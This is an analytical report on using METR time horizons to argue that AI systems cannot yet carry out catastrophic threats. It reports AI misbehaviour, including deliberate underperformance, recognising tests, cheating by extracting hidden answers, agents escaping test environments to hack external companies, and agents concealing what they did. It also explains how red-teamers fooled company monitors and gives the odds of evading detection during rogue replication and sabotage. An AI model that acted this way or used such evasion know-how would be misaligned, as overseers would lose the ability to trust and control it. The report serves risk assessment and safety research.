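Suppose the threat is a system that keeps a copy of itself running where its developer can't reach it. The system would have to move its files out of the company, find computers to run on, pay for them, and move again whenever someone discovered it. The evaluator crosses out any step the system could avoid, such as earning money if it could steal computing power instead. If the hardest remaining step would take a person 120 hours, the threshold has to be below 120 hours, because a system with a horizon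 that long would have an even chance of completing the step. The evaluator might halve the figure because a measured horizon can easily be wrong by a factor of two, and halve it again to allow for progress before the next test. The threshold would then be 30 hours, and the threat couldn't be ruled out this way for a system with a longer measured horizon.

These numbers are invented, and in a real case most of them would be guesses. If the evaluator had overlooked a way of doing the hardest step in 12 hours, the threshold should have been three hours instead of 30, and that error would matter much more than the width of a confidence interval.

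### METR's argument about GPT-5

METR spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. OpenAI summarises the work in the model's system card, the document on tests and safeguards that it publishes with a major model. METR judged three dangers unlikely: that GPT-5 would speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, that it would mislead them about its abilities or sabotage their work, and that it would replicate itself outside human control.

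GPT-5's measured horizon was about two hours 15 minutes, with a confidence interval of 65 minutes to four and a half hours. METR called this far from sufficient for the dangers it had considered. It also thought its conclusions would probably still hold after another improvement as large as the one from o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, to GPT-5. GPT-5's horizon was about 1.5 times o3's, which was one and a half hours. Another increase by that factor would give a horizon of about three hours 20 minutes, or six hours 45 minutes if GPT-5's true horizon was at the top of its interval.

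Both figures are well below the 40 hours that Rein gave as a rough level for much greater concern. GPT-5's time horizon would have to double about four more times to reach 40 hours, or three times from the top of its interval. That would take between one and two and a half years, depending on the starting point and on whether a doubling takes four months or seven.

METR based its argument on more than the time horizon. It found at least seven tasks at which GPT-5 never succeeded and was confident that the model, not a fault in the task, was responsible. A rule-out argument depends on genuine failures like these. The AI review of GPT-5's reasoning in 789 runs found no clear evidence of deliberate underperformance. Manual checks showed that GPT-5 sometimes identified that it was in a test and once named the exact METR task. In its answers to METR's checklist, OpenAI assured METR that it had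 not artificially suppressed any relevant abilities.

The margin for further development matters because METR evaluated the model late in its development. A model can cause harm before release if the company uses it internally or a thief copies it. METR pointed out that if it had found a significant risk, the best time to add safeguards would already have passed.

### The projection for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

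In November 2025 METR published a fuller argument about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model. It covered two threat models: a more than tenfold speed-up of AI research, and rogue replication. METR left out sabotage inside AI companies because it had struggled to decide which kinds to include, and because a convincing assessment might require working much more closely with the developer.

METR also changed how it defined the safety margin. It had previously judged that models somewhat more capable than GPT-5 were unlikely to pose these risks, as long as the improvement stayed within a stated amount. In the new report, it defined the margin as the next six months, and wrote in a footnote that defining it by the resulting improvement risks being circular.

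To project the worst case, METR resampled its data many times, as it does for confidence intervals. Each resampling produced a horizon for the model and a growth rate for OpenAI's models. METR started the projection 60 days in the past, in case OpenAI already had an equally capable model by then, and took the value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded. This gave a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026, five times the measured one. METR thought most reasonable projection methods would give a horizon under 20 hours.

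| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method, with cheating counted as failure | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Seven faulty tasks removed | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Cheating counted as success | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Both changes | 5 hours 15 minutes |
| Worst case projected for April 2026 | 13 hours 25 minutes |
| Upper limit METR used for its conclusion | 20 hours |

METR then asked what an agent with a 20-hour horizon could do. It would still fail more than half the time at jobs such as rebuilding a video game after only playing it, or setting up a language-model service that keeps working when hardware breaks. To make research ten times faster, a company would have to automate nearly all its engineering with hardly any supervision. In at least some areas, checking and correcting an AI's code takes more than a tenth of the time a person would need to write it, so staff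 who check everything can't become ten times faster even if the AI writes the code instantly. For rogue replication, the agent would have to outwit fraud investigators and the police, which METR expected to require much more reliability than its own tasks do.

METR treated its benchmark as an upper limit on real-world ability, because agents that solved hour-long programming problems also made disastrous mistakes when they tried to stock a vending machine or organise a party. It also gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two programming projects that it thought would each take a person more than 20 hours. The model and an early version of it failed all five attempts at both. METR concluded that the risk of an AI takeover from OpenAI's agents over the next six months was very low, unless a breakthrough or a very large increase in computing power broke the trend.

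The 20-hour figure is the weakest part of the argument. METR wrote that this level was still below what it considered necessary for catastrophe, but it didn't say what level would be necessary or list the steps of either threat with the time each would take a human. Readers therefore can't tell whether the true danger threshold was 25 hours or 250.

METR would also have struggled to use the suite to show that a system's horizon was below 20 hours. It constructed a hypothetical agent that matched the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. That agent's horizon was only about ten hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. METR could comfortably measure a three-hour horizon, but a model near the limit it was relying on would have solved almost every task in the suite.

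By the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours, had already passed the worst case projected for April. The projection covered only OpenAI's models, so this result doesn't contradict it. But another company's system reached that level within six months, so an argument that one developer's models are below a danger threshold is weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

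### Why a long horizon does not prove danger

Most catastrophic plans depend on several steps, and a plan can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely step. If a system has a 2% chance of completing one unavoidable step, the whole plan has at most a 2% chance, whatever the system's other abilities. An evaluator who finds such a step doesn't need to test the others.

A system can be likely to complete each step of an attack but unlikely to complete them all. With an 80% chance at each of five steps, it has a 33% chance of completing all five if the steps are independent. If they aren't, the chance could be anywhere from zero to 80%, depending on how often the failures happen together. Safeguards can lower the chance further. OpenAI places barriers for GPT-5.6 along the whole chain, so an attacker who completes one step can still fail at the next.

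Measurement errors threaten a rule-out argument when they make a system look less capable than it is, as broken tasks, a poor scaffold or deliberate underperformance can. For this reason, METR reran its analysis without the faulty tasks and asked OpenAI whether any known technique would greatly improve the model's results.

A short horizon also can't rule out a harm that takes little work. Someone with the right access can delete a company's backups in a minute. For such a threat, the evaluator has to look at what the system is allowed to access.

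### The thresholds that companies use

AI developers have written their own danger thresholds into safety policies. Most of the thresholds for AI research describe an effect on the research or a job that the AI could take over.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. In the 2025 version, a model reaches the High level if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. The Critical level is fully automated AI research. Signs of it would be an agent better than human research scientists, or several months of progress at a pace that produces a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

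As of September 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond its historical rate, and another for AI that can fully replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at a similar cost. Neither framework states its levels as task lengths.

Anthropic came closest to using a time horizon as a danger threshold. Its 2024 policy set a checkpoint at the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, as a warning that more serious abilities might be near. By METR's measurements, the best models reached two hours in 2025 and had passed eight by February 2026. The danger threshold itself was the ability to do all the work of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. Anthropic now publishes risk reports in which it argues for an overall level of risk. In August 2026 it said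 that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

Autonomy has a less settled place in these policies. OpenAI puts sandbagging (performing differently in tests than in real use) among its "research categories", which are abilities that it thinks need study but that don't meet its criteria for formal tracking. Google DeepMind asks whether a model could reason and act covertly enough to undermine human control, which again is hard to express in hours.

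Thresholds based on effects are close to the harm, so nobody has to work out how dangerous a given time horizon is. But they can give a very late warning. If a company waits until its research has run five times as fast for several months, it may already have built the systems it wanted to prepare for. A threshold based on time horizons can give an earlier warning, but people dispute how much danger a given horizon implies.

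Companies also use task tests to judge whether a model is near a threshold. For GPT-5, OpenAI used one that resembles a time horizon. OpenAI chose 20 problems from its own research, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day, and asked models to find the cause. GPT-5 had the highest score, 2%. METR's formula, using GPT-5's horizon of two hours 15 minutes and a slope of 0.6, would predict about 25% on eight-hour tasks and 11% on 24-hour ones. The comparison is rough because the teams that had worked on these problems knew the systems. Still, it suggests that GPT-5 was further from automating OpenAI's research than its horizon implied. OpenAI kept this test for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and didn't list a time horizon among that model's self-improvement tests.

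### Cyberattack, where there is direct evidence

Evaluators can measure time horizons for hacking in the same way as for other software work. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete unaided was doubling about every eight months and had passed one hour by mid-2025.

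Tests of whole attacks had similar results that summer. OpenAI had GPT-5 attack five simulated networks, 30 times each, and it never succeeded without hints. The smaller GPT-5-thinking-mini completed one of the attacks twice without hints, and with hints it was the first model to complete the hardest of the five. OpenAI thinks the smaller model probably did better because the larger one tended to produce shorter solutions. Ranking the two models by general ability would have put them in the wrong order for this threat.

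Pattern Labs, a security firm, gave GPT-5 another 36 hacking challenges. The model solved 17 of the 18 easy ones, eight of the 14 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. The firm concluded that GPT-5 would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker and couldn't carry out a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target.

Eleven months later, OpenAI disclosed that its most advanced models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to the test they were taking, and carried out tens of thousands of actions, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) records that Anthropic's agents also broke into outside companies' systems during security tests.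 It describes the agents as having escaped, whereas Anthropic said in September that a configuration error had connected them to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation.

If the UK institute's trend had continued at the same rate, the best models would have had a cyber horizon of about three hours in July 2026. Progress may have been much faster than that, or a break-in at a real company may not require a horizon close to 40 hours. An intruder needs only one way in and can try thousands of times, whereas a horizon describes average success over a set of tasks. Models could therefore have become capable of such break-ins long before they reached a threshold of 40 hours on general software tasks.

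The incidents are better evidence of ability than any horizon because they show directly what agents can do to real targets. But they can't replace the tests, because nobody knows how long the same intrusions would have taken a skilled person, and failed break-ins often go unnoticed, so the incidents don't give a success rate. They also don't show that an agent could do catastrophic damage, for example by disabling a power grid and keeping its operators from restoring it.

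### Replication and sabotage

Much of the software work in rogue replication is ordinary. The evidence from 2026 suggests that agents can already do a good deal of it, but that weaknesses in other abilities limit them.

In February and March 2026, METR examined the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (*Progress Report*, 2026). When progress was easy to check, agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down.

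The same agents therefore had a horizon of days or weeks for one part of the threat but couldn't carry out another part. The time a task would take a person isn't a good measure of how hard it is to do unnoticed. If a monitor has an independent 1% chance of noticing each suspicious action, an agent has a 61% chance of getting through 50 actions unseen and less than a 1% chance of getting through 500, whether those actions would take a person an hour or a month.

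Monitors can improve too. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes experiments in which a model worked on one software task while secretly trying to do another. Models with longer horizons were better at evading monitors and also better at monitoring other models. If a company upgrades its monitors as fast as its agents, a longer horizon won't necessarily make an agent harder to catch.

Acquiring resources has a similar problem. To rent computers for months, an agent may need a steady income and an identity that satisfies a bank. A person might open an account in 20 minutes, but for an AI most of the difficulty is getting past checks designed to stop impostors. Failure can also be permanent because a blocked account may expose the whole operation, whereas failures in METR's suite are rarely permanent.

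The harmful act in sabotage may be very short. A programmer can weaken a safety test by changing one line, but needs skill to know which line matters, make the change look like an honest mistake, and do it where reviewers won't look. An agent could need a detailed understanding of the company to plan this. It might also come across an easy opportunity during its assigned work, and a short time horizon is weak evidence against that possibility.

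Assessments of sabotage therefore rely more on motive and supervision. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". To test supervision, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile AI. According to METR's summary, the researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they could have read the researcher's planning notes. METR thought current models would find the same attacks very hard because they have to do most of their planning in writing that a monitor can read.

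### What replaces the horizon after saturation

A rule-out argument needs tasks that the system fails, and a saturated suite no longer supplies them. When few failures remain, the estimated time horizon can depend heavily on how cheating is counted, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model of June 2026. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. When METR (2026) counted cheating as failure, as it usually does, the 50% horizon was about 11 hours, with an interval of five to 40 hours. Counting the cheating runs as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding those runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks and gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

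METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Only the lowest is under the 20-hour limit METR had used seven months earlier, and its interval extends to twice that limit. By the standard of the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, the suite could no longer support the argument that a system is below the danger threshold.

METR nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate AI research and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. It based this on the model's scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend, which together suggested that the model wasn't far beyond the best existing systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 similarly reports that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as having very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new worrying tendencies.

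Evaluators can argue that a new system is safe by comparing it with an earlier one if the earlier system was safe and the new one is hardly stronger. This argument becomes unreliable when they repeat it. If each of six successive models has a time horizon 1.5 times as long as the one before, every step looks modest, but the last model's horizon is about 11 times as long as the original's. Evaluators eventually have to assess a model without relying on a comparison with its predecessor.

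In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, based partly on a survey of staff who had used the model. METR (2026) found the survey too small and its answer options too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no, and earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. METR added that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating all of it.

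METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported, in the months since the model's release, that the model had automated an important field of research. The lack of such reports is reasonable evidence for a model that many people use, but much weaker evidence for one that a company has used only internally for a few weeks, because outsiders would have had little chance to notice the automation.

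By August 2026, Anthropic's best task tests had saturated, as METR's had. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security writer's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because of the saturation.

METR has responded by assessing companies as well as single models. Its study of the four companies combined six benchmarks with information on how staff used agents. METR also set agents eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure, and examined incidents in which agents had exceeded their instructions or concealed what they had done. Agents often did this to finish a hard task or to appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain lasting power.

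METR's current proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, is to assess whether agents would attempt serious harm, whether they could get away with it, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's research. METR covered the last of these in its autumn assessment of Anthropic.

With this approach, a company can argue that a system is safe even if it has the skills to cause a catastrophe, provided the company would catch it trying. The argument then depends on how good the company's monitors are, and people have to keep attacking them to find out. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its staff and an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several ways around it that OpenAI hadn't known about.

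## Choosing the success rate that matters for the harm

METR's arguments about GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied mainly on 50% time horizons. METR uses 50% because it is the easiest success rate to measure, not because any catastrophe requires exactly that rate. A gang that breaks into one company in twenty can do enormous damage, while a saboteur has to escape detection by colleagues much more than half the time to keep going.

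The fitted curve is steepest at 50%, so a small error in the success rate near that point barely changes the horizon. With a slope of 0.6, mistaking a success rate of 50% for 51% changes the horizon by about 5%, but mistaking 98% for 99% changes it by more than a factor of two. Different types of curve also tend to agree more closely in the middle of the range of success rates than at the ends.

Marcus calls 50% a low bar. When the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Claude Mythos Preview had "broken" METR's graph, Marcus replied that this was true only at 50%, and demanding 80% or 95% success would leave plenty of room on the same tasks. He is right about 80%, since Naam puts the model's 80% horizon at about four hours, well within the suite's range. Marcus himself says there are no data at 95% and 99%. His objection matters most for work that nobody checks, and METR accepts that some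 tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating.

A reader who commented on Marcus's article pointed out that a 50% success rate is very useful when a person reviews the results and keeps only the good ones. Attackers can often do this, and many could manage with far less than 50%. A criminal who sends an agent against a thousand companies can see which ones it got into and ignore the others. Judging danger therefore requires horizons at very high and very low success rates, which evaluators can only get by assuming a shape for the curve.

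### Ord's half-life model

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed the simplest shape. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task's human time, however far it has already got. Success then declines with task length as radioactivity declines with time, and the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life:

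S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

S(t) is an agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. Doubling the task's length squares this chance, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

Setting S(t) equal to p and solving for t gives the horizon at success rate p, t = h × log₂(1/p). For a system with a two-hour half-life, the 80% horizon (0.32h) is 39 minutes, the 99% horizon (0.0145h) is one minute 44 seconds, and the 5% horizon (4.3h) is eight hours 39 minutes. Ord calculates that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does, and each additional nine of reliability takes another two years.

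Ord's model treats a task as a chain of steps in which any failure ends the attempt. If the model is right, agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes. Ord drew its curve over METR's results for six agents and judged, without a formal test, that it fitted about as well as the logistic curve, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15. The model fits human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so the model predicts a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

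The model also fits OpenAI's workplace figures for October 2026 poorly. Squaring the 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours gives 21% for tasks twice as long, but the reported rate was 35%. Differences in the kind of work in the two groups of tasks could explain part of the gap.

### Rivals to the half-life model

Long tasks may be harder because they are more likely to contain one very hard step, rather than because they have more steps to get wrong. The forum post *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* builds a model on this idea. It works like a raffle in which the task gets tickets in proportion to its length and the AI system gets tickets in proportion to its ability. The system succeeds if one of its tickets is drawn, so its chance is h/(h + t). This is METR's logistic curve with the slope fixed at 0.69, and the fitted slopes of 14 AI systems on TH1 ranged from 0.49 to 0.78.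 In this model the 5% horizon is 19 times h, more than four times as long as in Ord's. Ord replied in the comments that he considered his own model a first approximation and expected something to beat it.

Gus Hamilton (2026) let the failure rate change during a task by fitting a Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis. In terms of the 50% horizon, its formula is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

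When κ is 1, this is Ord's model, which has a constant failure rate. When κ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and dropped the assumption of a constant rate.

The difference between people and AI matters for long projects. A system with a κ of 0.6 and the same 50% horizon as people would complete 6% of tasks ten times that long, while people would complete about 20%. But Hamilton's figure for people comes from a group of mixed ability, which by itself would make their success rate fall more slowly as tasks get longer.

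The Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well. Each fitted better for seven of the 14 language models that Hamilton compared. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Barry also found that the two curves predicted results on unseen tasks about equally well. Yet, according to Ord, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's.

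Failure rates may not even fall within a task. For example, suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other, easier half. It completes 72% of one-hour tasks. If its failure rate were constant and the same for every task, it would complete only 4% of ten-hour tasks, but it completes 25% because it succeeds on half of the easier ones. The failure rate seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within every task.

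Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of constant failure rates can produce any logistic curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. A failure rate that rises within each task can produce the same curve.

Zhao used repeated runs of the same task to reanalyse METR's data and found no evidence that the failure rate falls during a task. For the five strongest models on TH1, the results suggested that the rate rises, or that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a human needs. This finding depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and on TH1.1 the effect disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with timed human baselines.

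The 80% horizon is also ambiguous because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. It could mean the length at which an AI has an 80% chance of completing a task of typical difficulty, or a task drawn at random. Zhao reports that this choice changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten in Jonas Moss's reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. A statistician who works with METR agreed with Moss that the estimate should average over the differences in difficulty. That seems right for judging danger too, since an evaluator rarely knows whether the tasks in a threat are unusually easy for an AI.

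### Claude Opus 4.5 far from 50%

METR's December 2025 result for Claude Opus 4.5 on TH1, which METR has since replaced, shows how much the choice of curve matters. METR's announcement, reproduced in the forum discussion *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, gave a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The half-life model would have predicted an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. METR attributed the wide gap between the two horizons to a flatter curve, because Opus 4.5 did relatively well on long tasks. One participant in the discussion said it completed about a quarter of the tasks between two and four hours long but half of those between four and 16 hours.

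METR's formula has only two adjustable numbers, so better results on long tasks can flatten the whole curve and lower the 80% horizon even if results on short tasks haven't changed. One of METR's researchers warns of this in the note on limitations and calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought".

The two published figures are enough to determine a logistic curve. The 80% horizon is 3.42 doublings shorter than the 50% one, and the logit of 80% is 1.39, so the slope is 1.39/3.42, or about 0.41. The logit of 99% is 4.6, which puts the 99% horizon 11.3 doublings below the 50% one, at seven seconds. The logit of 5% is −2.94, which puts the 5% horizon 7.3 doublings above it, at about 740 hours. Other curves give very different answers:

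| Curve for Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 5% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life, through the 50% point | 93 minutes | 4 minutes | 21 hours |
| Hardest step, through the 50% point | 72 minutes | 3 minutes | 92 hours |
| Weibull, through both points | 27 minutes | 2.5 seconds | 103 hours |
| Logistic, through both points | 27 minutes | 7 seconds | 740 hours |

The Weibull and logistic curves match both of METR's figures exactly, but their 5% horizons differ by a factor of seven. The longest task in the suite takes about 30 hours, so results from the suite can't show which curve is closer to the truth.

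The invented replication plan in the last section had an unavoidable 120-hour step. Opus 4.5's chance of completing that step would be 13% on the logistic curve, 4% on the Weibull curve, and about one in 30 million on the half-life model. The half-life model misses the 80% figure badly, which is a reason to discount it here, but the other two estimates fall on opposite sides of 5%. If an attacker needs a 5% chance, whether Opus 4.5 is a threat depends on the evaluator's choice of curve rather than on the data.

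### Retries

An attacker with a low chance of success can try again. If each attempt has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 5% chance each time, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

In practice, attempts at the same task are far from independent. An agent with an average success rate of 5% might have a 5% chance against every target. It might instead have a 50% chance against one target in ten and none against the rest, in which case the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts on a randomly chosen target is only about 10%. If it always beats one target in 20 and never beats the others, that chance stays at 5% however many attempts it makes.

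Fithian found that a system's runs on a task usually all succeed or all fail, so METR's data look more like the last two cases than the first. Zhao cites a study by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which found that the task length at which four runs have an even chance of all succeeding is only about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If the runs were independent, it would be nearly seven times shorter, given a slope of 0.6. Runs succeed or fail together because the agent either has what a task requires or lacks it.

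An attacker can get around this by changing the target. In all three cases above, making one attempt on each of 20 unrelated targets gives a 64% chance of at least one success. Targets that run the same software are less useful, because a defence that stops the agent at one will probably stop it at the others. The attacker can also use a different model or study why an attempt failed, which may make later attempts more likely to succeed than the first.

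Retrying also requires that the attacker can recognise a success and survive the failures. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and each failure carries a 10% risk of exposure that ends the campaign, an attacker with unlimited independent attempts succeeds only 34% of the time. If the exposure risk is 50%, the success rate falls to about 10%.

### The reliability each threat needs

The threat models therefore need very different success rates. A rough ordering, from the least demanding to the most, is:

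| Threat model | Success rate needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on any of many targets | A few per cent or less | Failures are cheap and success is obvious |
| AI research that a program can check | Possibly well below 50% | The developer can keep the best of many attempts |
| Rogue replication | Low to start, high to continue | One escape is enough, but later mistakes can expose it |
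| AI research that is hard to check | 98% or more for some tasks | Finding hidden errors can cost more than the work saves |
| Sabotage under monitoring | Very high for staying unnoticed | One discovery can end it |

The success rate that matters depends on the details of the attack. For example, an attacker who wants to disable one particular power grid can't switch to an easier target, and a failed attempt may lead the operators to strengthen their defences.

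A self-replicating agent that avoids fatal mistakes in 99% of weeks has a 59% chance of lasting a year, and one that avoids them in 95% of weeks has a 7% chance. But even if individual copies are unreliable, their number tends to grow if each starts more than one successor on average before it fails. For example, a copy that makes three attempts, each with a 40% chance of success, leaves 1.2 successors on average. This growth does not hold if investigators can trace all the copies through a shared account or supplier.

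For sabotage, the relevant measure is how reliably an agent can carry out a short action undetected. Running many copies is a disadvantage, because each copy adds a small risk of discovery and one discovery may be enough to warn the company about the rest.

The required success rate also changes the danger threshold. Suppose the hardest step of an attack takes 120 hours and a 5% chance of success is enough. Under the half-life model, the threshold would be a 50% horizon of 28 hours. The hardest-step model would lower it to about six hours, and a logistic curve as flat as Opus 4.5's would lower it to 47 minutes. METR's 20-hour limit for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would be cautious under the half-life model but far too high under the other two assumptions.

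### What it would cost to measure the extremes

METR estimates in its note on limitations that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. An agent with a 99% success rate fails only about three of 300 tasks, so a smaller or less diverse set could easily leave out the kinds of task it fails. Covering lengths from one minute to about 17 hours, with one range per doubling, would take ten ranges and about 3,000 tasks, 13 times as many as in TH1.1.

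The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero. Many would have to be very short, and METR says such tasks are harder to design and to time people on reliably. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the Weibull and logistic curves at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%. If they do, that trend would help estimate the speed of progress but not the reliability of today's systems.

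Low success rates are just as hard to measure, and they matter more for ruling out cyberattacks. If an agent fails all six of its usual runs on a task, then at the usual 95% confidence level its true chance of success could still be as high as 39%. Showing that the chance is below 5% takes 59 failures in a row. Repeating one task 59 times would be fairly cheap but only provide evidence about that task. For a claim about month-long work in general, METR would need at least 59 different month-long tasks, and the agent would have to fail all of them. Lee calculated that one human baseline of that length costs at least $8,000, so timing one person on each task would cost more than $470,000, even if everyone finished.

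## Converting a horizon into faster AI research

Evaluators tie time horizons to automated AI research more often than to any other threat model, mainly because METR's tasks resemble that research, much of which is writing, fixing and speeding up software. No defender is trying to stop the agent, and its failures usually waste only the developer's time and computing power, so even an unreliable agent can be useful. Faster research would also bring forward every other danger that depends on more capable AI. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defined rapid acceleration as progress more than three times as fast. Each year would then bring as much improvement as the three years from before ChatGPT to GPT-5.

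A horizon gives the chance that an agent completes a task alone. The pace of research depends on how much time people save by using agents, and on what else slows the work.

### How much time an agent saves

Thomas Kwa, the first author of the original time horizon paper, writes in METR's note on limitations that converting a horizon into a research speedup would still require measuring how long a person spends prompting the agent, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand. These measurements would have to cover tasks of each length and agents of each horizon. He thinks this would take screen recordings or logs from coding tools, which are much more detailed than benchmark results.

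In the simplest case, a researcher gives an agent a task that would take her t hours. She spends a share c of that time on instructions and checking. The agent succeeds with probability p, and if it fails she does the whole task herself. Her expected time is

t × (c + 1 − p)

so delegating saves time only if p is greater than c. If c is 20%, it isn't worth giving the agent a task that it completes 15% of the time.

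Suppose that her work would take 100 hours without AI. She can't delegate 40 of them, which go on choosing experiments and discussing results. The other 60 consist of equal amounts of half-hour, two-hour and eight-hour tasks. With c at 20% and METR's curve at a slope of 0.6, her hours would be:

| Kind of work | Without AI | Agent with a 2-hour horizon | Agent with a 4-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
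| Can't be delegated | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Half-hour tasks | 20 | 8.6 | 6.8 |
| Two-hour tasks | 20 | 14 | 11.1 |
| Eight-hour tasks | 20 | 19.4 | 16.9 |
| Total | 100 | 82 | 74.8 |
| Speed compared with no AI | 1 | 1.22 | 1.34 |

Doubling the horizon makes her only about 10% faster. Even an agent that never failed would leave her with 52 hours of work, 40 that she can't delegate and 12 of prompting and checking, so she could never become twice as fast.

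Kwa adds that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer. If checking and prompting rose from 20% to 25% of each task as the horizon doubled, the gain would shrink from 10% to 5%. But the example leaves out what the researcher could gain by rescuing parts of a failed attempt, running several agents at once, or trying things she would never have had time for.

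The time saved depends as much on the share c as on the success rate, but nobody publishes c. OpenAI reported a 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks. At that rate, a c of 20% would save about a quarter of the human time, and a c of 46% would save none.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

One way around the missing data is to start from what researchers produce. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa (2026) asks how much more research this implies. He uses the Cobb-Douglas formula, a standard economic model of output that needs more than one input. If AI helps only with code, it gives

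U = M^β

where U is the researcher's uplift, M is the increase in code, and β is the share of time that coding took before AI. With β at one half, an eightfold increase in code gives an uplift of about 2.8.

The formula assumes that more code can partly make up for less of everything else. If it can't, researchers will spend less time coding, and the eightfold increase implies that AI has made each hour of coding far more productive. If code can easily replace other work, they will spend more time coding, and a smaller gain per hour explains the same increase. Kwa found that these effects nearly cancel when M is close to e² (about 7.4). Across a wide range of assumptions about how far code can replace other work, the uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91.

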